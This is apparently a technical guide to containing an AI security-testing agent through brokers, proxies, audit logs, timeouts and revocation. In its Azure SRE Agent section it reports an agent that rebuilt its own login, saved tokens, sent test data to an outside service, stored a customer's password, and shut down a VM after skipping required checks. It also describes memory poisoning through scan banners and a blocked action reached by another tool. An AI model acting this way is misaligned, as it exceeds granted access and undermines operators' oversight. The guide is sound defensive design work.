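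The image mustn't contain any keys, and the operator shouldn't pass them in through environment variables, which every program in the worker may be able to read. If a tool needs a paid online service, the broker or the orchestrator makes the call and returns the answer.

A worker that can't start in its sandbox should not start at all. GitLab runs coding agents for software teams. By default, if the sandbox software is missing or lacks the privileges to create the sandbox, the agent's job runs without protection and leaves a warning in its log. GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting that makes such jobs fail. Even with that setting, GitLab can't guarantee the isolation when a team supplies its own container image, because the team then also supplies the sandbox program that GitLab looks for.

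### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft has rebuilt a commercial product on similar lines. Azure SRE Agent investigates and can repair faults in services that run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, so it is closer to a remediation tool than a scanner. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led Microsoft to redesign it.

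- The agent's login token for GitHub expired during a test. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk.
- It had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's password in a code repository, quoted it in its findings and stored it in memory with a note never to use it.
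- It had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the case resembled an earlier one in which that had been safe.

In the original design, the agent's reasoning, its tools and its credentials were all on one machine, so the agent could read and change the software that was supposed to control it. Microsoft now keeps the reasoning, the policy and the credentials in a trusted runtime and runs the model's code in a separate microVM. The model can do anything inside the microVM, but it reaches everything else through a narrow interface. InfoQ (2026) reports that the microVM service also runs cloud sandboxes for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant.

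The split addresses the GitHub incident by keeping the login code where the agent can't read it. Tools in the microVM get single-use handles, which a proxy exchanges for real credentials as requests leave. The proxy can also block the text-recognition service, even if the model tries to call it.

The password and the shutdown need other safeguards. A tool can return a secret as ordinary data, so Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from output before the model reads it. The shutdown used a permitted route and a valid credential, so isolation would not have stopped it. Mehta and Agarwal write that the agent can now read without asking, needs human approval for every change, and can't delete anything. They want to replace this with an independent check that weighs the operation, its target and the evidence for it, but they call that check the least settled part of the design.

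Customers may not get all of this protection by default. Mehta and Agarwal describe a network boundary that blocks all outgoing traffic unless a rule permits it. But Microsoft's network documentation lists "unrestricted" as the default mode, which lets an agent reach any address on the internet, according to Microsoft's *Network Controls*. A customer who kept the default might therefore still be exposed to the text-recognition problem. Microsoft's security overview also describes an "autonomous" mode in which the agent can make changes without approval. In one passage, the overview describes short-lived tokens going to the tool process itself, whereas Mehta and Agarwal's article allows that process only handles.

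The security overview describes running each tool call in a fresh process, which ends along with everything it started. This resets less than deleting the worker would, because a file left on the microVM's disk might survive into the next call. Microsoft has published no test results for the design, so the best evidence is its own engineers' account of a year of production use. The engineers report finding holes since the redesign, including a blocked action that the agent could still carry out through a different tool.

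### Misuse within scope, and memory

A worker with no secrets and no way out can still harm the machines it has permission to reach. In the port scan, an attacker could do little more than waste the job's time or falsify its results, because the proxy admits only opening packets to eight addresses. A worker for a penetration test can send attack code to its targets, and so can an attacker who controls it. Pasquini and colleagues list this among the problems they haven't solved, and say the remaining danger depends on how strict the network policy is. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026) makes the same point about a newer Microsoft product that gives agents permissions for one task at a time, noting that an agent with appropriate access can still come across a malicious instruction in a document.

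Manipulation in one job can affect later jobs through the model's memory. Suppose text in a banner leads the model to record that 192.0.2.10 is "approved for future scans". The orchestrator stores that note, so it remains after the worker is deleted, and the model may request that address next month. The broker will refuse the request because the address is out of scope, but it doesn't protect against notes that affect choices within the scope, such as "192.0.2.20 is a decoy, skip it".

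An ordinary user of a shared agent could plant a note in its memory that later guides an administrator's session. Microsoft's solution is to restrict which memories a session can read or change based on the user's role. That wouldn't have prevented the shutdown, because the agent applied a genuine memory to the wrong case.

Pasquini and colleagues know of no automated check that can reliably replace human judgment about what goes into an agent's memory. A person can approve a new plugin, but an agent writes to memory too often for anyone to review every note. The researchers recommend sharing as little memory as possible between jobs. Port scans can run without any shared memory, because the scope file contains everything the next scan needs. An agent that repairs servers is more useful if it remembers what worked last time, and Microsoft keeps those memories across sessions.

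## Audit identifiers: linking each action to a job, a permission and a person

When the orchestrator deletes a worker, it also deletes any evidence inside it. Other components therefore have to record what the worker did, and their records need shared identifiers so that an investigator can link them.

Suppose the firewall on 192.0.2.14 logs a connection attempt to port 22 at 20:11:42 on 3 November, and the machine's administrator asks who authorised it. The firewall's record has only addresses, ports and a time. An audit identifier is a unique value, created outside the model, that links records like this one to a job, a capability and a responsible person.

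### Five identifiers and who creates them

| Identifier | Example | Created by | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | port-scan-01, version 1 | The person who writes the scope file | The permission that the owner signed |
| Job | port-scan-01-job-2 | The broker | One part of the work, and the analyst who asked for it |
| Capability | 5b1e8c40-7d2f-4a93-b6c1-90e2f4d7a318 | The broker | The limits on that job |
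| Invocation | 7c0d52e19ab3f468 | The broker | One attempt to use the capability, allowed or refused |
| Worker | c41f9e0b27d8 | The software that starts containers | The environment in which the tools ran |

Separate identifiers are useful when one job involves several capabilities, invocations or workers. A remediation job may need separate capabilities for a web server and a database server, and use each of them several times. If a worker crashes and the orchestrator starts another, the worker's identifier changes but the job's doesn't. Five identifiers may look excessive for a port scan, in which each job has one capability, one invocation and one worker.

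The model does not create these identifiers. If it could label its own requests, it might copy an old identifier by mistake or use one supplied by a hostile banner. A request to scan 192.0.2.10 could then appear in the log under a job that the owner had approved.

Kubernetes, widely used software for running containers on many machines, has had a similar identifier for years. Its *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* describes an audit ID as unique and generated for each request, but the code documentation on pkg.go.dev says the server generates an ID only if the caller hasn't supplied one. Accepting the caller's ID can be useful between trusted programs. For example, Red Hat's *make oauth-proxy send audit ID with its requests* records a change that engineers made after requests had been failing somewhere between a proxy and the server. With the proxy's ID on each request, they could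 tell which ones had arrived. A model isn't a trusted program, so the orchestrator should discard any identifier in the model's output before contacting the broker.

Many people and programs will see these identifiers in logs, so knowing one must not grant any access. The capability ID only names a permission. To use that permission, a program still needs the right session or a valid signature.

### From the broker to the target

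The broker creates the capability ID when it approves the second job, and every component that acts on the approval needs a copy. A standard format exists for this. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a header named `traceparent`, which programs attach to web requests so that developers can follow one request through many services. For the second job, the broker could send this:

```text
traceparent: 00-5b1e8c407d2f4a93b6c190e2f4d7a318-7c0d52e19ab3f468-01
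```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace-id, which normally stays the same from one service to the next. Without its hyphens, the capability ID is exactly 32 digits long, so it fits there. The next 16 digits are the parent-id, which identifies the sender's current operation, here the invocation. Each service that takes part in the trace replaces the parent-id with its own, so the log also needs a separate field for the invocation. The final 01 means the sender may have recorded the request.

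W3C allows tracing systems to record only a sample of requests, for instance one in 100, because their purpose is to find faults and delays. An audit log must record every request, which is a reason not to use a tracing system as one. The two can share the header, but they need different rules for what to keep.

The header carries the ID only as far as the worker, because the scan function starts nmap as a separate program, which doesn't receive web headers. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, a specification from an open-source project for collecting traces and logs, describes how to pass the same value in an environment variable. nmap will ignore the variable, but a monitor outside the worker can read it and link the process to the capability. Unlike a key, the ID isn't secret, so it can go in an environment variable, but a hostile worker could change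 it.

For that reason, the orchestrator should keep its own record of which call it sent to which worker, and mark anything the worker reports as a claim. Kubernetes makes the same distinction in its audit records. One field holds the client's description of its own software, with a warning not to trust it. Another lists the addresses a request came through, all but the last of which the client can forge.

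nmap's packets have no field for a trace-id at all, so the egress proxy has to supply the link. When the broker approved the call, it told the proxy which worker address could send packets to which eight hosts, and under which capability. The proxy looks up each packet's source address in that list and writes the capability ID into its own log. It also has to note the time, because the worker for the third job may receive the same address after the second worker is gone.

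In this example all workers share the proxy's outside address, 198.51.100.7, which is the only one that targets see. Three records then cover the connection attempt that the firewall noticed:

```yaml
time: 2026-11-03T20:10:02.114Z
written_by: broker
event: invocation_allowed
engagement: port-scan-01, version 1
authorised_by: R. Menon
requested_by: analyst-17
job: port-scan-01-job-2
capability: 5b1e8c40-7d2f-4a93-b6c1-90e2f4d7a318
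invocation: 7c0d52e19ab3f468
action: tcp_port_scan
targets: [192.0.2.9, 192.0.2.11-192.0.2.17]
---
time: 2026-11-03T20:10:04.870Z
written_by: orchestrator
event: call_sent
capability: 5b1e8c40-7d2f-4a93-b6c1-90e2f4d7a318
invocation: 7c0d52e19ab3f468
worker: c41f9e0b27d8
worker_address: 10.20.0.6
call: tcp_port_scan, ports 1-1024, 50 per second
claimed_by_worker: started /usr/bin/nmap
---
time: 2026-11-03T20:11:42.306Z
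written_by: egress_proxy
event: packet_forwarded
capability: 5b1e8c40-7d2f-4a93-b6c1-90e2f4d7a318
worker_address: 10.20.0.6
source_seen_by_target: 198.51.100.7, port 40112
destination: 192.0.2.14, port 22
```

The investigator starts with the proxy's record, whose time, addresses and ports match the firewall's entry. The capability ID in that record leads to the broker's record, which shows that Menon authorised the scan and analyst-17 started it. The orchestrator's record identifies the worker and the call.

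This only works if something on the target's side recorded the packet. The remote-login service on port 22 probably didn't, because nmap's raw method ends the exchange before the service receives a connection. A firewall or network monitor is more likely to have recorded it.

If a team scans the same host every few minutes, a firewall clock that runs a minute slow could lead them to the wrong job. That won't happen in this scan, because only one of the five jobs covers 192.0.2.14.

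### What a useful record contains

Silverlock's model includes an Agent Activity Log, to which the components that enforce the rules write directly. The model's own account may supplement their records but can't replace them, because an attacker who influences the model's actions can influence its account of them as well. These are the fields he lists for every record, with values from the scan:

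| Field | Value for the second job |
|---|---|
| Task | port-scan-01-job-2 |
| Task template | TCP port scan, up to 8 hosts |
| Person who started it | analyst-17 |
| Current actor | orchestrator-session-3 |
| Component that enforced the rule | The broker |
| Operation | tcp_port_scan |
| Scope requested and scope granted | The same 8 hosts |
| Resource or destination | The 8 hosts, ports 1-1024 |
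| Policy result | Allowed |
| Version of the Trust Ratchet's state | Initial state, nothing removed |
| Outcome | Completed |
| Correlation identifiers | Capability, invocation and worker |

He adds the amount and sensitivity of the data returned, where that information is available. The record should also show whether an action read, created, changed or deleted something, since reading 10,000 records is a very different problem from modifying them.

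Besides the fields on this list, a security-testing tool needs to record the version of the scope file, because the owner may have widened the scope since the action. It also needs to record the person who authorised the work, who usually isn't the one who started it. The time is also essential, at least for matching packets.

Refused actions need records too. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that logs every denied action and the rule it broke. The design gives each piece of work a "Security Context" containing the user, the permitted tools, an audit token and an expiry time, and refuses any action without one. It also records whether a person, an alert or a schedule started the work. Otherwise, the record of a nightly scan might name "analyst-17" without showing that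 a schedule started it. Fatouros and colleagues have not tested the design, but their target is for an engineer with the audit trail to find the cause of a failed job within five minutes.

A single request can produce several records. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes separate stages for a request's arrival, its completion and a crash in between. If a broker also recorded each stage, an approval with no matching outcome would show that a job had stopped halfway.

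### Telling a test from an attack

An authorised port scan and an intruder's can look identical to the machine that receives them. It is safer to let the network's defenders look up individual connections in the proxy's log than to have them ignore everything from 198.51.100.7 for two hours, which would cause them to miss an attacker who had taken over a worker.

If the proxy has no record of a packet, the packet didn't come through the authorised route. The defenders should treat it as an attack even if it arrived during the test, because an intruder may choose that moment deliberately. If the proxy does have a record, the packet belongs to the test but can still be harmful. If someone has taken over the worker, the log will contain the same identifiers for their attack code as for the penetration tester's own.

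Outsiders who can't search the log need another way to find out who is probing them. *Attribution of Internet Probes* (Vyncke, 2023) suggests that whoever sends probes should publish a short description of them. The recipient looks up the domain name for the packet's source address and fetches `probing.txt` from that site. In an IETF draft of the document, the sample file gives a contact address, an expiry date and a one-line description.

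Another draft, IETF's *Probes Attribution* (2023), warns that this may not work when many machines share an address. The machines in this scan share the proxy's address, so the proxy's file could name the organisation and a contact but not the job. The sender can also put a link to the description inside the packet, but this scan's gateway drops packets that carry data. The file is only a claim by whoever controls the address. A recipient who suspects an attack should call the contact, who can search the log.

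During a web test, the tool could send the `traceparent` header to the target's server, which could then group all the requests from one job and might learn something about the tester's systems. W3C notes that a service can start a new trace at a boundary like the one between the tester's systems and the target. The proxy could do this by replacing the trace-id with a new random number and recording which capability that number stands for.

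### Making changes to the log visible

Somebody who has scanned the wrong machine has a motive to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including each record's predecessor in its hash:

```text
h(n) = SHA-256( h(n-1) ‖ r(n) )
```

Here r(n) is the exact text of record n, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same number. The log stores each hash beside its record.

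Suppose a fault in the proxy's list let one packet through to the excluded host, and someone later changes record 2 from 192.0.2.10 to 192.0.2.11. The checker starts at the beginning and computes every hash again:

| Record | Stored hash | What the checker computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: packet to 192.0.2.9 | h(1) | SHA-256( h(0) ‖ record 1 ) | Match |
| 2: packet to 192.0.2.11 (altered) | h(2) | SHA-256( h(1) ‖ altered record 2 ) | Mismatch |
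| 3: packet to 192.0.2.12 | h(3) | SHA-256( the wrong hash from row 2 ‖ record 3 ) | Mismatch |

The first mismatch is at record 2, the altered record. If the editor also replaces h(2) with a hash that fits the new text, record 2 passes and the first mismatch moves to record 3. To make the whole chain verify, the editor has to recompute every hash from record 2 to the end, which takes very little time and needs no secret key.

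Cutting off the end is even easier. If the editor deletes the last 500 records, the remaining ones form a valid, shorter chain.

The remedy for both is to keep a copy of the newest hash somewhere the editor can't reach. For example, the proxy could send its latest hash and record number to Menon's own system once a minute. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash, and a shortened one would lack a record whose number Menon's system already holds. An editor who acts quickly could still change records added since the last copy was sent, up to a minute's worth. CapSeal's prototype has a chain and optional signatures but leaves out this kind of outside anchoring. Silverlock leaves tamper evidence to whatever system stores the log.

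A chain can't reveal events that were never recorded, and it protects false entries as well as true ones. Comparing logs from different components can help detect both missing and false entries. Every packet in the proxy's log should match an invocation in the broker's log, and a packet without a match points to a fault or an intrusion. The logs should therefore be separate, each with its own chain, so that an attacker who controls the orchestrator can't also rewrite the proxy's records.

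### Records that never reached the file

Records can also go missing without an attacker. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system with a policy gate, a separate executor and an auditor, all of which depend on one log file with one record per line. When actions ran one after another, the log was complete. When several writers used the file at once, it wasn't:

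| Writers at the same time | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The writers had no lock to make each one wait until the previous one had finished. Jing doesn't trace how individual records disappeared, but two writers probably found the same end of the file and one overwrote the other's record. The test also produced 12 torn lines, which held only part of a record or a mixture of several. The log reader skipped these lines without a warning, so nobody would have noticed them without a separate check that counted them.

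In the fix, each writer takes a lock, writes its whole record in a single operation and flushes it to disk before continuing. Five tests with each number of writers lost no data, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. These results come from one program on one Windows computer, so the percentages won't carry over to other systems. But the fault could easily occur elsewhere, and a test with one writer would miss it.

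Even in the 40-host scan, the broker, the orchestrator and the proxy all write log records. If two of them shared a hash chain and both built on h(7), they would produce two different versions of h(8). Separate logs avoid this conflict, but each log must still add records one at a time.

Jing also found that searches slowed as the log grew. The system checks its log to see whether an approval is genuine and unused, and at 50,000 lines it took 164 milliseconds to find a new record and 676 to find the oldest. Reading backwards from the end cut the time for a new record to 0.83 milliseconds, but the oldest still took 228. The port scan makes 40,960 connection attempts, so a proxy that logs each one will nearly reach 50,000 lines in one evening. The broker shouldn't have to search those lines to check an approval.

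Some systems drop audit records by design. Kubernetes can send them to another server in batches. In this mode, it holds up to 10,000 records in memory by default and discards any that overflow. It also has a strict mode, in which a request fails if Kubernetes can't record its arrival. A broker should work like the strict mode and write its approval to the log before it tells the proxy to open the route.

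### Harm and exposure

Writing the log entry first prevents unrecorded approvals, but a recorded approval can still be wrong. If Menon's file lists the wrong address, the log will accurately record an authorised scan of the wrong machine. A log also limits damage only if somebody reads it in time. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, monitoring raised the alarm three days after the agents' first unsanctioned action.

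The log can itself be a security risk. Command lines may contain passwords, and a penetration test collects other people's credentials and files. An intruder who reads the log gets all of this, plus a map of the network. Kubernetes lets operators choose how much to record for each kind of request. For most requests that involve secrets, its sample policy records who made the request, when, and what it concerned, but not the contents.

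Designers disagree about how much of the model's text to keep. Fatouros and colleagues would log every prompt and model call, but they store references to sensitive evidence instead of copies where they can. Silverlock argues that useful logging doesn't require recording all prompts, reasoning or responses. For a port scan, his view seems right, because the three sample records identify the responsible people without any of the model's text. But an investigator who wants to know why a model requested 192.0.2.10 would need the prompt. A team could keep prompts in a separate store, with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date, and put only a reference in the main log.

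Logs about people need similar care because they record each analyst's working day, including what they did and when. W3C forbids personal information in the `traceparent` header, so analysts' names belong in the broker's log, behind its access controls. An account code such as analyst-17 keeps names out of copies sent elsewhere.

Deletion rules can conflict with the log too. Menon's file requires the team to delete the scan's results after 30 days. If the proxy also records the replies from each port, its log contains a second copy of those results, and the 30-day rule has to cover that copy as well. But deleting a record's text breaks the chain, since the checker can no longer compute its hash. The simplest solution is not to log the replies. Where a log has to include data with a deletion date, the chain can use a hash of each record in place of its text:

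```text
h(n) = SHA-256( h(n-1) ‖ SHA-256( r(n) ) )
```

The team can then delete the text and keep its hash, and the rest of the chain still verifies. Passwords should stay out of the log from the start, because if a record is little more than a password, anyone with the hash can try likely passwords until one matches.

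## Timeouts, quotas and revocation

Different components enforce the five time limits that together keep a scan from running past its permitted time. A log can show that a scan ran too long, but it can't stop the scan.

### Five clocks

| Clock | Example | What it limits | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command timeout | 560 seconds | One run of the scanner | The program that starts the scanner |
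| Worker lifetime | 580 seconds | Everything in the container | The software that starts containers |
| Capability time to live (TTL) | 600 seconds | Permission for this job | The broker and the egress proxy |
| Authorised window | 7,200 seconds | All work that the owner has signed for | The broker and the egress proxy |
| Broker decision timeout | 2 seconds | The wait for the broker's answer | The orchestrator |

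The command must end first, then the worker, then the capability, and finally the window. After the command timeout, the worker has 20 seconds to return its results. The container software then has another 20 seconds to delete the worker while the capability is still valid.

A scan can produce false results if its capability expires before it finishes. Suppose a scan needs 524 seconds but its capability expires after 500. The proxy drops the last 24,000 or so packets, nmap receives no replies to them, and the scan function reports those ports as not open, although no packet reached them.

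The first three clocks should count from the moment the capability becomes valid. If the worker took 30 seconds to start and the command timeout began only then, the scanner could run until second 590, but the container software would delete the worker at second 580, along with any results it hadn't returned.

The broker's decision timeout is outside this order because it limits how long the orchestrator waits, not the work itself. If the broker doesn't answer within two seconds, the orchestrator must treat the request as refused. CapSeal's broker can ask an outside policy engine for a decision, and Jin and colleagues designed it to refuse the action if that engine is slow or unavailable.

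Two seconds is too short for a human decision, so when a request needs a person's approval, the broker should reply at once that the request is pending and start a longer timer. The orchestrator also has to hold back anything that depends on the answer. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause an action until somebody approves it. In all five, another action from the same step could go ahead during the pause, and a rejection came too late to prevent it.

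### How long a full scan takes

Scanning ports 1 to 1024 takes only 164 seconds for eight hosts, so the scan's limits are easy to keep. Suppose R. Menon signs a new scope file that covers all 65,535 ports on the same 40 hosts, at up to 1,000 connection attempts per second, again within two hours, and the team updates its task template to match.

```text
65,535 ports × 40 hosts = 2,621,400 probes
2,621,400 ÷ 1,000 per second = 2,621 seconds, or about 44 minutes
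```

The scan fits the window, but a 600-second capability can't cover it. The broker therefore splits it into five jobs of eight hosts:

```text
65,535 ports × 8 hosts = 524,280 probes
524,280 ÷ 1,000 per second = 524 seconds
```

The jobs run one after another, as in the smaller scan, so nine hosts would take 590 seconds. That is within the capability's lifetime but longer than the command timeout.

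A single 45-minute capability would be simpler, but an attacker who took over the worker holding it could reach all 40 hosts for the whole scan.

These calculations assume that every port answers the first probe. Many firewalls drop unwanted packets without replying, and nmap can't distinguish a dropped probe from one lost in the network. Nmap's *Timing and Performance* explains that the scanner therefore resends the probe, and may do so many times on an unreliable network. Each job has about 36 seconds to spare before the command timeout, enough for 36,000 extra probes. If more than about 7% of the ports don't reply, a single retry of each uses up that time, even if the worker starts instantly.

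In the worst case, every port is silent:

| Retries per port | Probes for 40 hosts | Total time | Hosts that fit in one job | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,621,400 | 44 minutes | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 5,242,800 | 87 minutes | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 7,864,200 | 131 minutes | 2 | 20 |

With two retries, the scan no longer fits in the two-hour window, no matter how the broker divides it. The scan function should fix the number of retries with nmap's `--max-retries` option, and the broker should use that number in its calculations. Fewer retries make the scan faster but more likely to miss an open port when the network loses a packet.

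### The most that a job can do

A quota, a rate limit and a TTL together limit the number of actions that a job can take:

```text
actions ≤ min(quota, rate × TTL)
```

For one job of the full scan, the rate and TTL allow 1,000 × 600 = 600,000 packets. If the broker also sets a quota of 560,000, the limit is 560,000. (Some rate limiters permit a short burst above the rate, which adds the size of the burst to the second term.)

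The quota has to count packets rather than function calls. The sample capability for the smaller scan allowed one call, but one call to the scan function sends hundreds of thousands of packets, and a hostile worker can send packets without calling the function. The egress proxy should therefore enforce both the packet quota and the rate limit.

Limits on separate jobs can add up to more than the owner intended. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two other agents, each with a limit of one. Together they can buy two items without either exceeding its limit. The broker needs to keep a shared count of what remains for the whole task, and to check and reserve from it in one atomic step. Otherwise, two jobs could both pass the check before either reserves the last purchase.

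The formula counts actions but doesn't measure the harm each one does. A remediation job with permission to delete a database can do so in under a second, so neither a practical timeout nor a quota of one would prevent it. The Azure agent's mistaken shutdown of a virtual machine also took only one call. For actions like these, the capability has to exclude the action or the target. Time limits work best against harm that accumulates, such as a scan that overloads a network or a thief who copies records one at a time.

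### Making a timeout stop the work

Each component should receive the job's deadline and calculate the time remaining. If the orchestrator sent only "560 seconds" and the request waited 40 seconds in a queue, the scanner would run 40 seconds past the deadline. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for agent systems, requires that delegated permission never outlast the permission it came from.

 

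A timeout also has to stop every program that the command started. A scanner can start helper programs, and these may keep running after the scanner itself has gone. On Linux, the function can put them all in one process group and end the group together:

```python
def run_until(command, deadline):
    remaining = deadline - time.monotonic()
    require(remaining > 0)
    process = subprocess.Popen(
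        command, stdout=subprocess.PIPE, start_new_session=True
    )
    try:
        output, _ = process.communicate(timeout=remaining)
        status = "complete" if process.returncode == 0 else "partial"
    except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
        os.killpg(process.pid, signal.SIGKILL)
        output, _ = process.communicate()
        status = "partial"
    return output, status
```

This is enough for a well-behaved scanner, but a hostile program can leave the process group. The container software, which runs outside the worker, therefore has to destroy the whole worker at 580 seconds.

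Agent frameworks often do less than this. When Khan cancelled runs while a tool was working on a separate thread, all five Python frameworks reported to the caller that the run had stopped, but the tool then completed its action. In three of the six frameworks, a tool's action also took effect after the caller had received a timeout. Two of those three have no timeout for a whole run, so Khan used a general-purpose one. A fourth, CrewAI, kept the caller waiting past the deadline while the action took effect. These tests used very small programs and no language model, so they show that the faults exist but not how often they cause problems.

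Workers can send heartbeats, which are short messages at regular intervals. A missing heartbeat reveals that a worker has crashed, and the reply to a heartbeat can carry an instruction to stop. Khan compared how two versions of a task handled cancellation in Temporal, a system for running long jobs. The version with heartbeats detected the cancellation and changed nothing, while the version without them completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation.

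A hostile worker can send heartbeats and ignore the replies, so the proxy should rely on heartbeats from the orchestrator instead. It should give each job a lease, a short permission that lapses unless the orchestrator renews it. With a 30-second lease and a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the proxy closes the job's route within 30 seconds of losing contact with the orchestrator.

Renewal must not extend the original limit:

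```text
new expiry = min(now + 30 seconds, start + 600 seconds)
```

Without the second term, a compromised orchestrator could keep a ten-minute job running for hours. Silverlock applies the same rule to credentials, which an agent can renew during a task but not beyond the task's maximum lifetime. Renewal must not reset the quota either.

### Revoking permission early

Suppose a server begins to fail at 20:12, two minutes into a job, and Menon wants to stop the scan. The kind of permission the broker issued determines how quickly the scan can be stopped.

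The proxy can check a self-contained token without contacting the broker, so the token may work until it expires at 20:20, even after revocation. That gives a hostile worker 480 seconds to send up to 480,000 more packets. The broker checks a handle at each use, so the next call after a revocation fails.

A port scan, though, is a single call, which the broker approved at 20:10, so cancelling the handle doesn't affect it. To stop the scan, the broker also has to tell the proxy to close the route.

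That message can get lost on the way. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a test system with eight gateways that cached earlier permissions. Two receivers passed revocations on to four gateways each. The researchers then blocked one receiver's messages to its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways still let through all 112 of the 225 calls that were assigned to them. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. The researchers chose how to divide the calls, so the share of 112 in 225 does not measure how often revocation fails in practice.

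Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when every known gateway has confirmed it and a check over a set period finds no forbidden effects. For the scan, the broker should wait for the proxy's confirmation, then check the proxy's log for packets sent after that confirmation. If the broker can't reach the proxy, it can't revoke the capability there, and only the expiry time limits its use. Short-lived capabilities are therefore useful even in a system that can revoke them immediately.

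A tester's remote session on a server could survive a revocation, because many packet filters check the first packet of a connection and then admit the rest. Silverlock has the network close open connections or authorise them again when access is revoked. Surviving connections are barely a problem for port scans, because each connection in a scan lasts only a moment.

Work that has already left the worker is harder to stop. A remediation job might schedule a server to restart at 22:30. Revoking the capability and deleting the worker at 21:00 wouldn't cancel the restart, because the server now holds the instruction. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case in which a controller cancels a task and revokes its token, and the task's process exits, but a message in a remote queue can still cause a change. The paper proposes that every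 service that could carry out the work refuse anything that depends on the old permission and account for whatever it accepted earlier. If a service doesn't report back, the outcome is recorded as unknown, however long the controller has waited.

Their protocol depends on a complete list of those services, which few organisations are likely to have. Their tests also used no real outside services. A simpler precaution is to leave scheduling out of the capability, so that a job can change a server only while the job is running.

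None of the ten agent-security benchmarks that Chen and colleagues reviewed tests whether a system can revoke a capability.

### When a timeout causes harm

Stopping a port scan at a timeout leaves the scanned machines unchanged, but stopping a remediation job may leave a change half-finished. For example, a job might stop a web server, replace a settings file and restart the server. If the job times out after the first step, the website stays down.

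The job can avoid some of this itself. Before it stops the server, it can check that enough time remains for all three steps. It can also write the new settings to a separate file and then swap the files in a single operation, so that an interruption leaves either the old settings or the new ones intact.

Other interruptions need a separate clean-up job, because the original capability may have expired or Menon may have revoked it. The clean-up job gets a fresh worker and its own narrow capability, for example to restore the saved settings file and start the web server. A person should write the clean-up steps in advance, since the model that planned the failed change may have been misled. The authorised window must also include time for clean-up. If a change and its clean-up can each take ten minutes, no change should start after 21:40.

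Timeouts also lead to duplicate actions. When a request times out, the orchestrator doesn't know whether the service carried it out, and trying again may do it twice. Operations are safest to retry when they have the same result however many times they run. Setting the memory limit to 8 GB meets this condition, but adding 2 GB raises the limit each time.

If an operation isn't repeatable, every attempt should carry the same operation identifier so that the service can recognise a repeat. The invocation identifier in the audit log is unsuitable because it changes with each attempt. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a language model may respond to a timeout by rewording the request, splitting it or choosing another tool. The service may then treat the result as a new operation. The orchestrator should therefore find out what happened to the original request before it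 lets the model try another route. Until the outcome is known, the broker should count the action against the quota.

The last kind of harm is lost evidence. According to its manual, nmap's `--host-timeout` option gives up on a target after a set time. According to Woodbury, in *[Patch] Output partial results after host timeout*, a host that was 95% finished when it timed out produced no results. Miller (2020), in *[RFC] Partial results for timed-out hosts*, proposed a way to keep partial results and noted that users had long wanted this. Versions may differ, so a team should check what its own copy of nmap does.

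Killing nmap from outside can lose even more, because nmap scans hosts in groups and reports them only when the whole group has finished. The worker can avoid this by running nmap once per host. Each run takes about 66 seconds, and the worker returns its results before starting the next, so a timeout during the eighth run loses the results for one host instead of eight. But each host then receives 1,000 attempts per second for about a minute, whereas scanning all eight together would spread the load. If the servers are fragile, Menon may prefer to scan them together and risk losing more results, or to set a lower rate for each host.

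The results also have to show what the scan didn't cover. The scan function returns only true or false for each port, so the report could easily show an untested port as "not open". A third value, "not tested", prevents that. The orchestrator should pass the job's "partial" status to the final report, which might then list 39 hosts as complete and 192.0.2.17 as partial, with the ports that still need a scan.

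## Testing the limits and comparing the two designs

A scope file that excludes 192.0.2.10 records what the owner wants. To learn whether the finished system enforces the exclusion, the team has to try to scan 192.0.2.10 and see whether any packet arrives.

These tests should run on a rehearsal network with no connection to the real one. The team puts its own decoy machine at the excluded address, so packets from a failed test reach only the team's equipment. In one of Jing's experiments, two attack commands reached the live system through an administrators' network share and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the loss, and Jing restored the file and excluded such commands from the next run.

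### Seven acceptance tests

The tests below use the capability for the second job, which covers 192.0.2.9 and 192.0.2.11 to 192.0.2.17, lasts 600 seconds and allows one call.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | Record in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded host | Requests a scan of 192.0.2.10 | The broker refuses, and the decoy receives nothing | Broker: `denied, target_excluded` |
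| Expired capability | Makes the first call at second 601 | The broker refuses | Broker: `denied, expired` |
| Reused capability | Makes the permitted call twice | The first call runs, and the broker refuses the second | Broker: one `allowed` and one `denied, quota_used`, with different invocation identifiers |
| Job changed after approval | Replaces 192.0.2.9 with 192.0.2.20 on the way to the worker | The scan function refuses before it starts nmap | Orchestrator: `worker_refused, outside_capability` |
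| Unreachable broker | Cuts the link between orchestrator and broker, then requests a permitted scan | The orchestrator gives up after two seconds and starts no scan | Orchestrator: `denied, broker_timeout` |
| Full audit disk | Fills the disk that holds the broker's log, then requests a permitted scan | The broker refuses and opens no route | Separate alert system: `audit_write_failed` |
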